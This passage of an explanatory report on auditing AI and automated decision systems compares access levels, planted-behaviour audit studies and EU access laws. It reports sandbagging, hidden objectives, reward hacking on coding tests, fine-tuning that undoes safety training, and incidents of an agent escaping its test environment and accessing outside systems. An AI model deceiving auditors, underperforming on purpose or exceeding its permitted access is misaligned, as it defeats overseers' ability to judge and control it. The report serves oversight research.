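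A tester might have discovered the function without the code by calculating many results by hand and noticing that some didn't match the program's. But the laboratory had refused to share either the program or its code, and the tester would also have needed samples with the right mix of common variants. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), experts hired by the defence in another case, report that flaws in other DNA programs and in breathalysers often went undiscovered until someone reviewed the code for a court.

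New York's highest court also criticised the lack of outside review. In *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) wrote for the court that having the same organisation as the program's only developer and only user was "an invitation to bias". The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program, but it upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless.

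### Gradients, activations and further training

Reading the code reveals little about a neural network, and nobody can yet read its parameters as a set of rules. Examiners instead use the parameters to run calculations they could not run from outside. Three of these calculations are especially useful.

The first uses gradients to trace an output back to the inputs, so that an examiner can estimate the effect of a change without making it. For missed appointments in the invented benefits office, with s as the score, the formula is

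gradient = 0.8 × s × (1 − s)

The 26-year-old claimant has a score of 0.71, so the gradient is 0.8 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.16. This gives an estimated score of about 0.55 with one fewer missed appointment and 0.38 with two fewer. The actual scores are 0.52 and 0.33. The estimate is less accurate for larger changes because the gradient changes with the score.

This is unnecessary for a formula with five parameters. In a large network, though, the computer can work backwards through the layers and get the gradients for all the inputs in a single pass, instead of sending a separate query for each one. If the benefits office used a network to read letters, the examiner could see which words the classification "weak" was most sensitive to. A large gradient at the claimant's name would be a lead, and the examiner could check it by changing the name and running the letter again. The method doesn't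 work for models like Rotterdam's, which use decision trees. A tree's score stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Gradients also help examiners search for failures. A program repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most increases the chance of a wrong output, instead of trying inputs at random. Casper and colleagues report that this finds weaknesses in image systems much more effectively than unguided search. It is harder with text because a word cannot change by a small amount, but researchers have found ways to do it. The programs often produce strings that look like nonsense and that no human tester would think to type. Some of the most effective attacks on closed commercial models began as searches on open ones, whose gradients anyone can calculate.

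The second kind of calculation uses the activations. With access to the whole network, an examiner can train probes on every layer and change the activations to see whether the output changes, which read-only access to a few layers does not allow. This can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Testers with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If no classifier can predict from the network's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot will not adapt to the difference. It still isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

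An examiner can also perturb the network's activations directly to provoke failures that would be hard to trigger with any particular text. If the network still behaves well, the examiner has more reason to be confident in it. Casper and colleagues describe this kind of testing as an active area of research.

Finally, the examiner can train the model further. Developers often train a model not to do something harmful, but the model may still have the ability to do it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety measures. Suppose the benefits office says it has trained its letter-reading model to ignore signs of nationality. An examiner could train a copy on a few dozen letters labelled by nationality. If the copy quickly learns to predict nationality from new letters, the office's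 original training probably suppressed the model's use of nationality without removing its ability to detect it.

This result needs careful interpretation because the examiner may have taught the model something new. To check, the examiner could train a similar model that has never learned to link names with countries on the same few dozen letters and compare the results. Even a clear result shows only what the model could do after more training, and the office may never train it that way. The result matters most if the office plans regular updates or if outsiders can obtain a copy of the model.

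### The invented formula, fully open

For the invented benefits office, white-box access means seeing one line:

z = −3 + 0.8M + 0.5A + 0.6L + 1.2(L × Y)

The examiner sees that the last term applies only to people under 30 with a weak command of the language. It multiplies their odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3, on top of the effect of weak language skills. An examiner with black-box access who tested only older claimants would have missed it.

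Without the last term, young claimants with weak language skills would face an investigation only after three missed appointments, as older ones do, instead of after one or two.

But the examiner cannot tell from the formula how many such claimants there are, because it would be the same whether the office had three or 3,000. The examiner would have to count them in the office's files.

The formula also doesn't show whether these people really are overpaid more often. The office may have derived the 1.2 from thousands of randomly chosen cases or from very few. If its past cases included only ten young people with weak language skills and it had overpaid five of them, their odds of being overpaid would be 5/5. If it had overpaid six, the odds would be 6/4 and the logarithm would be 0.41 higher, about a third of the 1.2. To judge whether the 1.2 is reliable, the examiner needs the past cases,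 an account of how the office chose them, and the results of checks on randomly chosen claimants.

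## How much deeper access improves an audit

An auditor with full access to the invented benefits formula can immediately see what queries could easily miss. Real systems are rarely so simple, and researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Several teams have measured how much deeper access helps by planting known flaws in models and counting how often an examiner finds them.

### The argument for looking inside

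Casper and colleagues argue that input-output testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that there are none. The results also depend on which inputs the examiner thinks to try. An owner who knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Queries can also test only the system as a whole. Suppose the benefits office removes names from claimants' letters before a language model processes them. An examiner who sends the same letter under different names would see no difference in the results, but couldn't tell whether the model is unaffected by names or never receives them. If the office later stopped removing names, that result would no longer apply, but an examiner who had been able to test the model with the names left in would know what to expect.

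Casper and colleagues also think a weak audit can do harm, because a system that passes it may earn trust it doesn't deserve and escape closer checks. They fear that regulations will adopt today's practice of black-box auditing. While lobbying over the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

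### The argument for testing from outside

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and often the best basis for one. Their first reason is that queries test the finished system, not just the data or code behind it. This supports testing the finished system but doesn't justify withholding the parameters, since an examiner who has them can run the same queries.

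The other reasons given for black-box testing are more practical. An examiner can use the same test cases on a points table, a decision tree or a neural network, and can repeat the test when the owner replaces one with another. Black-box testing also takes less money and technical skill than testing with deeper access. To audit a firm's human recruiters in this way, an examiner would have to bring them all together to judge invented applications, and they could hide their prejudices during the test. With a program, the examiner can run the same applications as often as needed. Black-box access also reveals the least about the owner's design and data.

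Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The companies in the dispute over election chatbots objected that the tested version was not the one voters used. Their paper lists, among its open problems, how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the system in use.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a regulator should ask for by default. Casper and colleagues want more access wherever a system deserves more scrutiny. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access that a particular question requires, partly because nobody can tailor a large auditing scheme to every design.

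The two papers agree on more than this suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones on language models, and that deeper access alone doesn't make an audit rigorous. Cen and Alur accept that queries may not show whether a system treated a particular person unreasonably. They also give an example where outside-the-box access would have helped. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Its data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula's objective might have asked the company years earlier to justify the weighting.

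Much of the remaining disagreement comes from having different audits in mind. New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to calculate how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and Cen and Alur doubt that this takes more than black-box access. Missing data is the harder problem, because the city's rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity. Applicants who didn't state them are left out of the comparison, and access to the model's weights would not change that. Casper and colleagues worry more about rare and serious failures of large AI models, which an average rate would not reveal.

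### Planted behaviours and an AI examiner

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of audit tools so far. The researchers trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, with sample conversations that show it or with invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

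The examiner, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on each model.

| What the examiner could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
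| Chat, and a black-box tool that it had to operate alone | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that wrote many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that made the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a white-box tool that pushed the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but they require more access than an ordinary chat website offers. The examiner has to control the exact text the model receives, including the parts that normally mark who is speaking.

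How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Where they had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Where they had used sample conversations instead of documents, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

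The difference could be large in individual cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The examiner found this in one run out of 16 with plain chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to regulation and criticism of government. Two of the black-box helpers did better, with 15 each. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from the AI company Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped to expose it. A black-box helper succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 because the model, when it had to write the user's messages, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

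### Why a revealing tool may not help the examiner

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could bring up relevant evidence without helping the examiner reach the right answer. In two thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing plain text, the examiner never tried it. When the examiner could choose the opening words of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helpers made such a difference because they produced many varied attempts without waiting for the examiner to think of them.

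A tool can also distract the examiner. The tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the examiner spent its time following these up.

Good evidence still needs interpreting. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the examiner responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not work out what the model was doing.

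Some of these results would probably differ with a human examiner. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and an expert who had asked for access to the activations would probably examine them. But an AI examiner can read hundreds of replies without getting tired, so it may get more out of black-box tools than a person would. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful tool design to matter less as AI examiners improve.

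The scoring was also generous. Every model had a planted behaviour to find, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. An auditor who published ten accusations against a benefits office, only one of them correct, would be of little use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that results from planted behaviours may not apply to faults that arise on their own.

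### Models that decide from a list of inputs

None of those 56 models makes decisions about people. The 720 small language models that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained for *Pando* are closer in form to systems that do. Each model answered a yes-or-no question from ten named inputs, for example whether to buy a car with a given price and colour. It followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those inputs. An AI examiner saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its other decisions.

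The researchers also varied what the models said about themselves. Some gave the true rule as their reason, some gave a false one, and others had no training in giving reasons. The table shows how often the examiner's predictions were right:

| What the examiner had | True reasons | No training in giving reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
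| Ten decisions and the best white-box method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

If a model explains itself truthfully, asking for its reasons works at least as well as examining its internals, but an examiner usually doesn't know whether those reasons are true. The white-box method, which relies on gradients, gave about the same result in all three cases, so its main advantage is that false explanations don't affect it. Other ways of reading the network, including sparse autoencoders, brought no reliable gain, mostly because they detected which inputs the model was reading about rather than which ones affected its decision.

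The gain also depended on how many decisions the examiner saw. With three decisions instead of ten, the gradient method led by about ten percentage points when the models gave false reasons or had not been trained to give reasons. The lead shrank as the examiner saw more decisions. The examiner received randomly chosen cases, and one who could submit matched pairs might need the gradients even less.

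One reason for caution is that the training used to make these models damaged their general abilities, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method and ran the tools again. One white-box tool, which reads half-finished answers from a network's middle layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. It may therefore work better on real systems than the first experiment suggests.

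Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used a much stronger AI examiner and models trained on data from real people. They built eight models from the records of an international stroke trial, including a logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. Each model predicts death or disability from 25 inputs. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at a point that made no medical sense.

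The examiner, GPT-6 Astra, could only send queries. It audited each flawed model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, usually listing it first. It missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The subgroup flaws were about as large as the extra 1.2 that the benefits formula adds for young claimants with weak language skills, so the examiner would probably have found that too.

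But it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a check they had fixed in advance. Most of these failed reports described something the model really did, but the effect was too small to matter. The rest, 15% of the 1,089, described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. A simple program that searched for the same three kinds of flaw found all 24 without false alarms, although its makers knew what to look for and had designed the check.

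Seeing the weights made little difference. The researchers asked the examiner to write a formula that imitated each of the two unflawed neural networks. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions when the examiner had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study of simulated clinical networks by the same researchers, AI examiners also did as well without the weights as with them, and their performance depended instead on whether they could run calculations.

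This is good evidence for Cen and Alur, at least for models with a few dozen inputs, but the conditions were favourable. The examiner could send unlimited queries and received an exact risk each time. A benefits office that revealed only "investigate" or "don't investigate" would be harder to audit. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, which a real examiner would have to think of.

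Deeper access can help an examiner much more when the examiner can understand what it reveals. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), AI agents looked for one known security flaw in each of 20 programs. They found and confirmed it in 67.0% of runs with white-box access and 32.7% with black-box access. Access to a hand-written rule system like BOSCO or the New York DNA program would probably also help an examiner more than access to a neural network's weights.

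### A team of human examiners

Human examiners don't necessarily do better than AI ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people, run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to sandbag, or do worse on certain tests than they could. The other team had to work out which two. A company could use the same trick to make its system look harmless in an audit.

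The examiners first had 160 working hours in which they could query the models and probe their activations, but not retrain them. They classified only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless ones and missing one of the other two. The first team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, which looked suspicious in conversation and misled the probes.

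The examiners then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer restored its full performance, and the examiners found the sandbagging model they had missed. Some harmless models also improved, so the examiners still got only two out of five right, slightly worse than chance. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new access and how much from the extra time. The contest shows that such an audit can fail, but one team and five models are too few to estimate how often this happens.

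Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest that went better, in which three of the four human teams found a language model's hidden objective.

### Tests that alter the model

In that contest, changing the models revealed more than looking at them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Casper also argues that black-box access is insufficient. The team compared five tests that use only inputs with six that alter the model's internals, using 65 versions of a small language model that had undergone training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge.

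The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. One version with the relevant knowledge supposedly removed answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The most effective input-only test raised this to 28%, so an examiner limited to such tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective test that altered the model's internals raised it to 66%.

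On 64 of the 65 versions, further training brought back at least as much knowledge as the best input-only test. Che and colleagues then tried a private input-only test from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of them had not seen. Further training matched or beat that test on 60 of the 65 versions. An examiner who can retrain a model therefore gets a cautious estimate of how badly it could fail, including on inputs nobody has thought of yet.

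Such an estimate can greatly overstate the risk from a system whose weights stay with the owner. Members of the public can type what they like, but they can't retrain the model, so 28% may be closer to the real risk than 66%. Che and colleagues also checked whether the internal tests help predict the worst result that inputs alone can produce. Adding them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, so the predictions accounted for about 69% of the variation instead of 59%. The gain is modest, and it comes from versions of a single small model.

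### Matching the access to the question

These experiments support each side for a different kind of audit. A capable examiner with plenty of queries seems to need little else to find a fairly large fault in a model with a few dozen inputs. Being able to retrain a model matters more when the examiner wants to know the worst it could do. Reading a network's internals without changing them has so far brought small and unreliable gains.

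None of the experiments measured what examiners gain from documents, training data or the owner's own tests, which Casper and colleagues also want them to have. This is a large gap, because in Rotterdam such material was at least as revealing as the model. Another reason to ask for data is that an examiner can describe a model accurately without knowing whether it is right about people. Liu and Yang's examiner listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, but only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later.

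The table gives the least access that is likely to answer each question.

| Question | Least access | What else the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system flag one group more often than another? | Black-box: past decisions | Each person's group |
| Is it wrong more often about one group? | Black-box: past decisions | What was actually true, ideally for people chosen at random |
| Would one different detail have changed a decision? | Black-box: queries | The person's exact inputs |
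| How close was someone to the threshold, and how much does each input count? | Grey-box: scores and the list of variables | Enough queries, or the formula if it is short |
| What did the system receive that day, and which version was running? | Grey-box: logs | Assurance that the log is complete and unaltered |
| Does the program contain a step that no document mentions? | White-box: the code that makes the decisions | Someone who can read it, and cases on which to measure its effect |
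| Did training remove an unwanted ability or only hide it? | White-box: permission to retrain a copy | A similar model that never had the ability, for comparison |
| Could a large network fail in some rare and serious way? | White-box, though no access can rule it out | Time, and several different kinds of test |
| Why does the system treat a group worse, and what would repair it? | White-box and outside-the-box | The training data, and the model before and after any repair |
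| Did the builders choose a sensible target, and what problems did they know about? | Outside-the-box | Knowledge of the field |

A claimant who disputes a single decision may need much less access than a regulator deciding whether a benefits office can keep using its formula.

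## How examiners are given access, and how owners protect what they show

Some regulators can demand access to an automated decision system by law. Most other examiners see only what the owner agrees to show them, and owners agree more readily if they can protect their trade secrets and other people's data.

### Access by law

| Law | Who may see what | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office: documents and other information, and the model itself, including source code | It may test a model if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole |
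| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities: documents, training and test data, and sometimes source code | They may see the code only if they need it and checks based on data and documents have not been enough |
| EU Digital Services Act | Auditors whom a large platform hires: all relevant data and premises. Approved researchers: non-public data | The platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must study risks to society and be able to protect the data |
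| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Data protection authorities: all personal data and information they need, as well as premises and equipment | The investigation concerns the use of personal data |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor: whatever data the employer or supplier provides | The auditor has no legal right to demand more |

The strongest of these powers cover general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

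Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

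Asking for documents is a mild use of these powers. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Testing a model takes specialists, and the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

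Most systems that decide about welfare, credit or jobs fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Until then, a national authority has no high-risk requirements to enforce against the invented benefits office. Some countries may not be ready even then. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would act as their contact point was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026. Programs whose rules people write entirely by hand, such as Spain's BOSCO, are generally outside the Act.

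The Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, whose systems decide which posts people see and which accounts to suspend. Each platform pays for its own yearly audit, so the law includes rules to protect the auditor's independence, such as a ban on fees that depend on the findings. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. A platform may object that a request endangers its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

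The Commission has also used its own powers under this law. In January 2025 it asked the social network X for internal documents about its recommendation system, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers who struggle to get public data can expect at least as much resistance when they ask for internal records.

Data protection authorities have broad powers over any organisation that uses personal data, including welfare offices and lenders. The Dutch authority investigated how the tax administration handled childcare benefits and found that a model selecting applications for checks used nationality as an indicator. It fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could not have learned this from the tables of predictions it had. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company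 that claims trade secrecy against a customer must show the disputed information to the authority or a court.

New York City's much narrower law requires only a comparison of selection rates, and the employer publishes a summary. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' applicant data if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

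Few employers seem to publish audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law. It covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. A right of access to the tool would not help much if nobody checks whether the audit took place.

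### What "appropriate" access means

Makers of general-purpose models can use an EU code of practice to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators of the riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define this in practical terms. It says only that appropriate measures may follow best practice, match the state of the art or be more innovative than that. The three access levels that they propose are an attempt to fill the gap:

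| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, a version without safety training, and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, how well the filters work, and brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
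| AL2 | Also word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and fine-tuning on the examiner's data | Also the model's tools and settings, and detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards an objective the examiner sets | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | An even larger jump, or a release that depends on the result |

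The code gives 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. Evaluators need this time to adapt their tests to the model and repeat those that fail. An evaluator with one week would hardly have time to read full test transcripts, so more information would be of little use. If a company cannot offer more time, giving evaluators word probabilities partly compensates, because they then need fewer samples.

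A single label can hide a weakness in one respect. For example, an evaluator who had access to every gradient but only a week to work would not fit any of the levels. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may offer more in one respect than in another, so a report should state what was offered in all three. The proposal is also somewhat circular, because the levels depend partly on what companies already do. If "best practice" means common practice, companies can keep the standard low by all offering little access.

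The levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. They would be less suitable for testing the language model that reads claimants' letters at the benefits office. An examiner checking whether it treats migrants unfairly would need real letters and the correct answers, which none of the levels includes.

### What evaluators receive in practice

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week before Anthropic released it in 2025. Charnock and colleagues give the period as "less than a week" in one place and one week in another, so it was at most a quarter of the time the code recommends.

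Some evaluators have received more than ordinary access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes details of how their safety filters worked, along with the filters' scores. Companies have also confirmed facts without showing the evidence. When the non-profit METR evaluated an OpenAI model, the company stated that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, a statement METR could not check. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access to a closed model.

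Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this was too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Investigations after an incident can be as short as tests before a release. Leicht's *Send them in* describes evaluators who had six days to find out what had happened, and had even that only because the developer had invited them.

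In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what this access should involve. Evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data and rooms as senior staff who do comparable work, and talk to employees in private. They should publish their findings, with a time limit on the company's redactions, and should not lose their funding over unwelcome results.

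OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at the company's offices, reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Six people from Apollo Research were to spend four months examining training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

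A dispute followed within three weeks. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the agreement without reading it. OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers of the findings should at least learn what Apollo could not examine.

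The AI Office is still asking what access is appropriate for embedded evaluators, how long they should have it, and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. These are among the questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, which invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027.

### Voluntary promises and their limits

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. Its four assurance levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry one out. The paper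 recommends the lowest level now for all leading developers and the second level soon for the most advanced ones.

It also recommends that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The benefits office, for example, could invalidate such an assumption by lowering its threshold.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits developers to less. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorse independent evaluation in general terms, but the developers commit to supporting it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A company could argue that it already meets this commitment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group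 CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

Under a voluntary arrangement, even a generous one, the owner can choose whom to invite next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because it cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether they will be invited back. In an invented example, an evaluator writes a favourable report because of this fear. A published contract and guaranteed funding would help, but the company could still refuse future access. An examiner with legal powers doesn't need an invitation. The AI Act lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give some outsiders the same protection.

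### Analysis on the owner's computer

Structured access lets an examiner analyse a model without being able to copy it. In the simplest version, the model stays on the owner's server. The examiner sends a request through an interface, for example to calculate which words in a claimant's letter had the largest gradients. The server checks that the request is on a list of permitted analyses, runs it, returns the result and logs what the examiner did.

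This gives the examiner many of the advantages of white-box access, but the results can reveal parameters. Suppose the benefits office's interface returned a score of 0.711 for the 26-year-old claimant and a gradient of 0.164 for missed appointments. The gradient is the parameter times s × (1 − s), where s is the score, so the examiner could divide 0.164 by 0.711 × 0.289 and get the secret parameter, 0.8, from a single request. The owner therefore has to limit the number and kind of requests.

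Totals can also reveal personal data. If an examiner asks how many of 200 claimants the office flagged, then asks again about the same group without one of them, the difference shows whether the office flagged that person. The server therefore has to check requests in combination as well as individually.

The owner has to pay engineers to build and supervise the interface, and the examiner has to trust that it runs the right model. A dishonest owner could connect it to a copy altered to perform better. To detect this, the examiner can collect decisions directly from claimants and check whether the interface reproduces them. If the copy would decide 5% of cases differently, an examiner who checked 60 randomly chosen decisions would detect it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). A copy that differed only in rare cases would probably go undetected.

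### Supervised reading rooms

Some material, such as source code, internal test reports or meeting minutes, is more useful to read than to query. An owner can put it on an offline computer in a supervised room. The examiner signs a confidentiality agreement, leaves phones outside and works under a temporary account that records which files they open. Before the examiner leaves, someone checks their notes for trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team.

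Banks, drug makers and other regulated industries have long used similar arrangements. Rotterdam's offer of an offline computer in its basement would have been one. The technology is cheap, but the method takes a lot of staff time on both sides. Examiners may not be able to install their own tools or ask an absent colleague about a strange line of code, which matters if they are checking a program as complicated as the one behind Houston's teacher ratings.

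The examiner can see what the documents in the room state, but can't be sure the owner has provided all of them. An index of every document, or the full history of changes to the code, makes gaps easier to spot. If the history shows that programmers changed a file in March and the room contains only the February version, the examiner knows to ask for the March one. Examiners also need to know who decides what counts as a trade secret in their notes, because an owner with that power might stop them from taking an embarrassing finding out of the room.

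### Secure hardware

With both of these methods, the owner can learn the test cases by watching what the examiner does. A secure enclave is a protected area inside a processor whose contents even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It can hide the model from the examiner and the test cases from the owner.

Suppose an examiner wants to test the benefits office's letter-reading model on 2,000 private letters:

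1. The office and the examiner agree on a short program that runs the model on the letters and outputs only the error rate for each group.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer has built in. Both sides check the signature, which is called an attestation.
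4. The office sends the model and the examiner sends the letters, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the program, sends both sides the error rates and deletes the rest.

If the hardware is sound, the attestation proves which program ran, but not that the office supplied the model it uses for real decisions. To check this, the program can output the model's fingerprint, which the examiner compares with fingerprints in the office's decision log. This only helps if the log is reliable.

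Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. A more serious problem is that the owner usually has physical possession of the machine. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from processors with this kind of protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which outside hackers rarely have. An examiner who suspects the owner of cheating should therefore ask for a machine in a neutral data centre.

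### Zero-knowledge proofs

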